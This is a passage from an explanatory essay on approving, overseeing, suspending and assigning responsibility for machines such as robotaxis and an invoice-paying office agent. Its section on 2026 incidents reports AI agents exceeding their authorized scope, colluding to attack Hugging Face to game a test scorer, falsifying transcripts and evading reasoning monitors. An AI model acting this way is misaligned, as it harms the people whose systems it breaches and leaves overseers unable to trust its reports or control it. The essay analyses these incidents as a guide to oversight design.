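| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 76% |
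| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | The same | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts, assuming crashes are independent. For example, 64 crashes are consistent with an underlying average of 49 to 82. Over 50 million miles, that is 0.98 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate of 4.06. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The intervals account for chance but not for an unfair comparison, which is the more serious worry.

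### Whether the comparison is fair

Differences in reporting are the biggest difficulty in comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Until June 2025, American driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 cases and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, or might have, in 22% of them.

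Other readers might have classified some cases differently. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the same test, and it put 26.8% of comparable cases in those categories, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.59 and the reduction would be 61% instead of 68%. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Either change would make the reduction smaller, but most of it would remain.

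Empty cars also confound the comparison, because about half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the driverless car, which leaves fewer people to hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was injured in 44%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% below the human rate.

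Towing can also be a misleading sign of a serious crash, because companies often tow a driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. In the federal reports Jang studied, the driverless car alone was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. If a researcher counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars would appear to have over ten times the expected share of reversing accidents. That excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle are counted.

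Results also vary by city. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. People would have had roughly two crashes in that distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would reverse the result.

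Robotaxis are newer than most cars, but that explains little of their safety advantage. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. A comparison with professional drivers would also be useful, since they are the people a taxi company replaces. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted one with Uber trips in San Francisco, but it used data reported to a state regulator, which then covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data are good enough yet for this comparison.

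None of these comparisons uses the British standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, however, Waymo would fall short of the standard only if careful and competent drivers crashed less than a third as often as the average driver. In the invented example they crash 71% as often. Waymo therefore probably meets the standard for overall crashes on city streets in those places. The data don't support the same conclusion about other companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

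### Equal averages with unequal risks

Even if an office's agent makes exactly as many mistakes as clerks do on average, the two aren't equally risky, because the same agent may be working in thousands of offices.

Take 10,000 offices, each with its own clerk and one difficult payment a year. Each clerk gets it wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others. With n clerks and an error probability of p, the expected number of mistakes is np, or 100, and the standard deviation is

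√(np(1 − p)) = √99 ≈ 10

In nearly every year, between 70 and 130 payments go wrong.

Now give every office a copy of the same agent, and suppose the copies share a flaw. In one year in a hundred, something triggers it, such as a new style of forged letter, and all 10,000 copies fail. In other years none do. The expected number of mistakes is still 100 a year, but the standard deviation is

n√(p(1 − p)) = 10,000 × √0.0099 ≈ 995

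Real cases lie between these extremes. If the mistakes of any two delegatees have correlation r, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r))

If r is only 0.01, that comes to about 100, ten times the figure for independent clerks. Nobody would notice a correlation this weak by watching two clerks. The example slightly favors people, because real clerks aren't independent either. Many learned from the same textbooks and receive the same scams.

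This difference makes the agents much more expensive to insure than the clerks. If each mistake costs £400, the expected loss is £40,000 a year in both cases. A reserve of £52,000 would cover the clerks in almost any year. For the agents, it would go unused in 99 years out of 100 and cover about 1% of a £4 million loss in the other, so an insurer would need access to the whole £4 million. If investors want 8% a year for committing their money, insuring the clerks costs about £44,000 a year and insuring the agents about £360,000. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies, but each new customer using the same agent would increase the insurer's losses in the same bad year.

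Copies of a machine are also harder to test than independent clerks. A year of results from 10,000 clerks amounts to 10,000 trials, but a year of results from 10,000 copies is a single trial, because it shows only whether the trigger appeared that year. By the formula for trials without a failure, it would take 299 years without the trigger to show that it appears in fewer than one year in a hundred. Testers would learn much more by varying the letters than by adding copies.

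Using several products helps somewhat. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that competition could lead to safer systems because companies would develop the technology independently and could combine it for redundancy. If ten unrelated agents each served 1,000 offices, the standard deviation would fall from 995 to about 315. That assumes their flaws are unrelated, but separate teams of programmers have tended to make the same mistakes. The robotaxi market also has little competition, with Waymo providing more than 95% of rides in the United States, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*.

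One advantage of shared flaws is that a single correction can repair every copy. If the forged letters arrive over several weeks and someone notices after the first hundred payments, the other 9,900 offices may lose nothing. A machine whose average error equals a person's can therefore be good enough if the total harm is just the sum of the losses and somebody can afford the worst year or stop it early, but not if the worst year would bankrupt the insurer and leave thousands of suppliers unpaid.

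### What people demand

Many people seem to ask more of machines for reasons unrelated to correlation. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could stake a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, such as how well business-school applicants would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

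Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants and found that people were reluctant to adopt driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. They attributed this partly to aversion to algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some considered driverless cars and others considered human-driven ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable.

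Drivers who believe they are safer than average are often mistaken, but they can be right. In the invented example, people drive 90% of miles at below-average risk because a minority of dangerous driving raises the average. A careful driver who refuses to ride in a car that only matches the average is right about her own risk, but she would be wrong to conclude that the car should be kept from everyone else, including drunk drivers.

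In other experiments, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm Appreciation*) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect was weaker among experts and when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since these participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and his co-authors also reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. All this suggests that the standard people hold machines to depends on whether they have seen mistakes and whether they keep some control, rather than being fixed at a higher level than for people.

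British opinion on the legal standard is similarly mixed. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. The department later held six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the standard. They supported it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. Participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test instead.

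### When a stricter standard is justified

A regulator may have to consider what the public demands, because a safe machine benefits nobody if people refuse to use it. But public demand for a standard doesn't show that the standard is right, and the arguments for a stricter standard support different requirements.

Flaws shared by every copy of a machine justify larger reserves, more varied tests and a way to stop all the copies quickly, but not necessarily requiring a lower average error rate. In the clerks example, halving the chance of a bad year would not reduce the £4 million lost if one occurred.

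The argument from unfamiliar errors is that people have adapted to each other's mistakes but not to a machine's. Jang found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, with relatively few single-vehicle crashes and about eight cases of being rear-ended for every one in which they rear-ended someone else. These figures are favourable, but averages can hide strange failures. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how, in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Eight months later, a Waymo car caught a metal barrier and, where most human drivers would probably have stopped, pushed it along, scraping five parked vehicles.

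The essay concludes that "fewer crashes than human drivers" is a poor goal by itself because it can hide failures like these, and proposes aiming for "zero repeats" instead. Taken literally, zero repeats is as unrealistic as zero crashes, but the essay's practical proposal is sensible. When one company's car behaves dangerously, the regulator would make every company test for that behaviour. Requiring cars to stop safely after hitting something addresses this danger more directly than a stricter limit on total crashes.

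The same essay cites research that people tolerate risks they choose about 1,000 times more readily than risks imposed on them, and suggests that robotaxi passengers are more like airline passengers than drivers. Passengers give up control but can decline the ride. Pedestrians don't have that choice, though they never agreed to share the street with human drivers either. This difference is a reason to check each group's risk separately, as the British draft would, but it doesn't obviously justify a stricter limit for machines than for people. Waymo reports that its cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

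Another complaint is that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. If so, the remedy is to decide in advance who is liable. A lower failure rate would not solve the problem, because the victims of the remaining failures would still have nobody to hold responsible.

Uncertainty provides the best argument for a margin in the average itself. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 serious crashes a year in some region, and driverless cars could take over all the driving. The tests suggest that they would have 10% fewer crashes, but there is one chance in ten that the tests missed something and the cars are twice as dangerous as people. The expected number of crashes avoided in the first year is

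0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

so it would be slightly better to wait. If the tests suggest 80% fewer crashes, the same calculation gives 620 crashes avoided, and waiting a year to remove the doubt would be very costly. An authority can therefore accept weaker evidence for a machine that appears much better than people than for one that appears slightly better. It can also start with a few cars, which limits the harm if the bad possibility turns out to be true.

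Delaying the release of self-driving cars can leave people exposed to preventable crashes. Waymo estimated that at four million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly better than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, and early failures can also cause delays. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, damaged public confidence and shut down both programmes.

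If waiting another month to let the agent start takes 20 more hours of a clerk's time at £30 an hour, the delay costs the office £600. If a month of tests lowered the chance of a £49,000 fraud by two percentage points, the tests would be worth £980, and the office should wait. If they lowered it by only half a point, they would be worth £245, and the office would do better to let the agent start.

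## Keeping a machine within its limits after approval

Once the office lets its agent pay bills, it also depends on the agent's scope compliance, which is how reliably the agent stays within its mandate. A record of doing the work well is weak evidence of scope compliance.

Suppose the office can choose between two agents, each of which would handle 400 invoices a month. Agent A gets 99.5% of them right but exceeds its mandate on one in 200, so in a typical month it makes two mistakes and oversteps twice. Agent B gets 98% right but exceeds its mandate on one in 5,000, so it typically makes eight mistakes a month and oversteps about once a year. The office should probably choose B. Because the mandate caps each payment at £500, a wrong payment within it loses no more than that, and the office can often get the money back. Nothing caps the cost of an action outside the mandate, which might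 be a £30,000 transfer or an email that ends a supply contract.

If software can't enforce a limit in the agent's licence, the agent has to notice and respect it, or somebody watching has to step in. Suppose the office allows the agent to handle only invoices for goods, because it never tested the agent on building work. If 2% of the invoices are for building work and the agent recognizes nine in ten of those, it will still handle about ten a year by mistake. The office can't predict from its trial on invoices for goods how well the agent will handle those ten.

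### What the office needs to see and control

The Defense Science Board wants people to be able to tell, while a machine is working, whether it is still within its "envelope of competence". In its 2016 study, the Board asks for four properties: observability, predictability, directability and auditability.

Observability means that the people working with a machine can see the relevant facts about what it is doing. The invoice agent could have a screen that shows which invoice it has open, which supplier records it has changed and whose reply it is waiting for. A list of payments wouldn't be enough, because the agent also sends emails. The office can test the screen by asking a colleague to use it alone to describe the agent's current work.

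A machine can be observable without being predictable, because its current state may not show what it will do next. A payment agent could publish a list every morning of the payments it intends to make at four o'clock. The finance manager can then object and count how often the actual payments differ from the list.

Directability means people can correct or stop the machine in time. If the agent makes a payment every two seconds and the manager needs five minutes to reach the bank's website, 150 payments go out before she can stop it. At £500 each, that is £75,000. Releasing payments in one batch an hour would give her time to act. She should also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, by cancelling its login rather than sending it a message it has to read and obey.

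To make a machine's decisions auditable, the Board asks for an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind them. The office should keep the agent's log on a system the agent can't write to, along with copies of the documents as they were when the agent read them. The office can also record the agent's stated reasons, but only as the agent's own account.

The Board also wants the machine to have some awareness of itself and its surroundings. This can be as simple as tracking its battery level or as demanding as recognizing that its designers' assumptions no longer hold. The invoice agent would need to detect that an invoice is in an untested language, or that the order database hasn't updated since Tuesday, and then stop. To test this, the office could give it 100 documents, 20 of them outside its limits, and count how many of the 20 it refers to a person. The office should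 also count how many of the other 80 it refers, because an agent that refers every document would catch all 20.

All this helps less if the person and the machine are pursuing different goals. The Board mentions airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew tried to stay on the approach path while the flight computer tried to abort the landing. Similarly, if a manager is trying to conserve cash while the agent is clearing a backlog, both may do their jobs well and the account may still run out of money.

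### Agents outside their mandates in 2026

The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

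The agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Most of the agents in the test never joined the message board, so this rate doesn't apply to agents in general. But the result suggests that testing agents one at a time may reveal little about how they behave together.

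The agents also damaged the record that an auditor would need. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer, not people. The investigators couldn't rule out having missed larger ones.

The models were running without their normal safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The main model was an unreleased internal research model from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

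Similar incidents happened elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a security test that began on 25 July. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models. The instructions said which networks were in scope and named several systems that weren't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes two further cases. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests, after a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed files that weren't public.

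AISI also used a simulation to measure how often this happens. It switched off the filters that normally block such activity and gave OpenAI's models a security task. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

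Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic. An out-of-office message that says "please use your judgement while I'm away" could easily cause the same problem in the office. The office should count only approvals that the manager enters in the payment system.

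OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the launch announcement, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be right, because whether a model stays within its authorized scope depends on the task, the instructions and the tools as well as the model. The models may also have noticed that AISI's environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or less freely if it thinks someone is watching.

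In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is evidence that a developer can treat staying within scope as a separate condition for release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

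The models' skill has kept growing. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Again, the safeguards were off, and no human defenders opposed the models. AISI gave the models only an objective, so the test measured their skill and showed little about whether they stay within a permitted scope. The result still matters for keeping machines within limits, because newer models may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones.

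None of these rates applies directly to the office, which wouldn't tell its agent to break into anything. But the office can learn from what set off the July incident. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible. An office also has tasks that nobody can finish within the rules. For example, an invoice for £700 may be due today while the only person who can approve it is on a plane. The agent should leave the bill unpaid and tell someone.

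An ordinary trial would count a refusal as a failure, even when the task can't be completed within the mandate. If 5% of the tasks are of this kind, a fully compliant agent scores at most 95%, while an agent that ignores the mandate can score 100%. The office should therefore deliberately include some of these tasks and mark a clear refusal as correct.

### Why a person watching is a weak remedy

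The usual answer to such risks is to have a person supervise the machine. The Defense Science Board distinguishes a person in the loop, who confirms each action, from a person on the loop, who watches and intervenes when necessary. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why both jobs are harder than they look. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. But people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour, and operators lose the skills they need to take over if they don't practise them. Bainbridge also observed that the operators of her day had learned to do the work by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

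There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, but the doctors were experienced and each period compared was only three months long.

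Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

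In the earlier example, the finance manager caught three of the agent's four bad proposals a month. If seeing the agent's proposal cuts her catch rate to 45%, about two bad payments go out instead of one.

Supervision can get worse while results improve. If the agent gets good enough to make only 0.4 bad proposals a month, and the bored manager catches just 30% of them, 0.28 bad payments go out each month, still far fewer than before. The office has little reason to object when the mistakes are routine, but it is dangerous to keep relying on her to catch a rare forgery or a rare case of the agent exceeding its limits, because she has had almost no practice at either.

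One person can also oversee only so many delegatees. If an agent works alone for an average time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, that person can serve at most

(N + I) / I

agents without falling behind. With 27 minutes of work between questions and three minutes to answer each one, the limit is ten. In practice it is lower, because questions don't arrive evenly. If a new kind of letter puzzles all ten agents at once, the last one waits 27 minutes for an answer. The formula also counts only the questions that agents ask, and an agent that doesn't know it has left its limits won't ask any.

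The July incident was far larger than this. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours, or about five working weeks, to read them. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do much of the reading, though they say those agents were often unreliable.

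Automatic monitors can read everything, but someone has to review their alarms. Suppose the office's agent takes 4,000 actions a month, four of them outside its mandate. A monitor that catches 90% of the oversteps and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions would produce about 44 alarms, fewer than four of them real. After a few weeks, the manager may start dismissing alarms without looking. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning in tests that mostly instructed them to try.

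A supervisor is more useful if the office designs the job around these weaknesses. The office can plant a few forged invoices among the agent's proposals and measure how many the manager catches, as airport security systems do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. It can have her process 20 invoices a week without the agent, which takes an hour at three minutes each. And it can reserve her attention for decisions that software can't restrict, such as whether to drop a supplier.

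### When to suspend the permission

OpenAI's experience in July is a reason to decide in advance what would justify suspension, because warnings are easy to explain away otherwise. The company saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and it concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The office can work out roughly how surprised it should be. Suppose it believes that its agent oversteps at most once in 5,000 invoices. If that is true, the chance of seeing an overstep in a month of 400 invoices is at most

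1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 7.7%

and the chance of seeing two or more is about 0.3%. One overstep is therefore a reason to narrow the permission and investigate, and two in a month are strong evidence that the office was wrong about the agent. A falsified log entry should lead to suspension straight away, because the office would need that log to judge everything else. So should a payment to a forger, or the discovery that the agent has a power nobody meant to give it.

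Suspension is also cheap for a small office. Checking every invoice again for a week takes about five hours, or about £140 of a clerk's time at £30 an hour. The suspension pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a £49,000 fraud by 0.3 percentage points or more. This assumes that somebody in the office can still do the work. If the clerk has left and the manager is out of practice, the partners may keep running an agent they doubt because they have no alternative.

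Anyone who sees a problem, including the most junior person in the office, should be able to stop the agent. Restarting it should require more authority, perhaps the approval of both partners, since someone under pressure to clear a backlog has a reason to call the problem solved.

### How pilots, products and AI developers return to work

Other fields have more experience withdrawing permission. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's certificate, immediately if safety requires it, and can order her to take a new examination. She can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. She must also stop flying if she knows she has a medical condition that makes her unfit to fly. A car maker that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator and repair every affected car free of charge, but owners can usually keep driving until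 the repair.

| | Pilot's suspension | Car recall | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A violation, or doubt about competence or health | A defect in a design or batch | Incidents involving its own models |
| Who decides | A public authority, subject to appeal | The maker or the regulator | The company |
| What it covers | One pilot | Every affected car | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
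| What ends it | The end of a fixed term, or proof of fitness | A repair | The company's judgement that its safeguards are adequate |

Dealing with a faulty agent requires parts of both older procedures. Copies of an agent share its faults, as cars of the same model do, so suspending only the copy that misbehaved would leave the others running with the same fault. But if the fault lies in the agent's judgement, the developer can't fix it by replacing a part and has to examine the agent again.

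Cruise faced both procedures after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars to change how the cars responded to a collision. The recall dealt with the defect but didn't restore the permits, because a software update wasn't evidence that the company's reports were reliable.

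After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, to establish "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models would behave as intended. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

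That pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI first had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It then resumed training without giving the models internet access. Business Standard reports that OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate.

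Restoring a narrower permission is sensible and matches the evidence, which was mainly about whether the models could get out. The evidence gives much less reason to think that they had become less inclined to try. METR wants investigations to go further, The Decoder reports, with independent researchers examining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July, so its work wasn't limited to the 11 days. But it set the conditions for resuming and itself decided that it had met them. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, but they announced this three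 weeks after training had resumed.

Passing a test after a repair doesn't prove that an agent is reliable either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Suppose the office suspends its agent for paying a £700 bill without approval while the manager was away. A successful rerun of that case would show only that the vendor had fixed that case. The office should ask the vendor for the cause, then test the agent with different sums, excuses and absent staff. The agent would have to pass 299 such tests without a failure for the office to be 95% confident that it oversteps in fewer than 1% of such situations. If the office hides ten tests a week in the ordinary post, this takes about seven months, during which the agent can propose payments but not make them.

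## Who answers for delegated work, and what should not be delegated

Suppose the agent passes all 299 tests, goes back to work, and a year later pays a forger £4,900 that the office owed to Harlow, the stationer. If the clerk had done this through carelessness, Harlow could blame her and the office could dismiss her. If she belonged to a licensed profession, its regulator could end her career by striking her off. The agent has no career to lose, however well it does on tests.

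### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour, even in principle.
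3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

The first premise fits ordinary machines. If a car's brakes work as the manual describes and the driver still hits a wall, the driver answers for it. If the brakes fail, the driver has an excuse and people turn to the manufacturer. But if a machine keeps learning, its manual doesn't stay accurate. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

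Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose one of them bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers built it to make its own choices, its commander didn't order the attack, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers it unethical to use these weapons. How much a responsibility gap matters depends on the task. The office doesn't need such a strict rule, since paying bills isn't wrong just because a payment might go astray with no one to blame.

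The first premise is too strict. Someone who leaves a bonfire unattended is to blame if it spreads, even if they couldn't predict which shed it would burn down. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make this point about negligence, which depends on whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that after the published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, anyone who deploys an agent knows or ought to know about that kind of harm. The finance manager can predict that a letter will eventually fool the agent, even if she can't predict which one.

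This makes her responsible for deploying the agent without precautions. But if the office took every reasonable precaution and the agent still paid the forger, there may be nobody to blame. Blame is only part of what people want after a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no public official who can justify a decision to citizens, or nobody who feels a duty to prevent the next harm. A careful office could accept that nobody is to blame and still deal with the other three.

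### The delegator, the maker, or both

One reply is that the delegator should answer for whatever the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what military robots do. A general who had accepted it would have a strong reason to ask how well the robots work. But she could agree to take the blame without deserving it. If she took every precaution, punishing her might satisfy the public, but she would still have done nothing wrong.

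Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests professional credentials that would make their holders strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, meaning that they would pay for errors even if they had been careful. This works better for assigning financial losses than for assigning blame. Suppose an accountant signs 1,000 AI-produced tax returns a year, one in 200 contains an error, and each error costs a client £2,000. She would owe £10,000 a year on average, so she would need to charge £10 more per return to cover it. If checking halved the error rate and cost her less than £5 per return, she would have a financial reason to check. Clients could also sue her for errors, and her profession could strike her off.

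Responsibility could also fall on the vendor, which knows more about the agent than the office does and can correct a flaw in every copy. But the vendor didn't choose the office's permissions or decide to let the agent pay new suppliers unsupervised. If the vendor had to pay for all losses, the office would have less reason to be careful. A court may soon clarify part of what developers owe the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

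It seems more sensible to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, adopt a useful rule from research on shared control that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. A firm with 40,000 invoices a month breaks this rule if it makes one finance manager responsible for every payment. She has the authority to stop any payment but can't read all the invoices, so the firm has someone to blame for payments that nobody controls.

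### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They think a person's presence isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on isn't in control in any useful sense. They also think a person may control something that happens much later and far away. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

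A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Good results don't prove that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the office's agent might catch the forgeries in a trial only because they all came from free email accounts, whereas the office cares whether the supplier really sent the letter.

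The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

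The two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although nobody intends harm, none of them meets the tracing condition. The office would be in the same position if the vendor's engineers knew that the agent could read white text on a white page, but the finance manager accepted responsibility for the payments without knowing this. The vendor could close this gap by telling her, without improving the agent.

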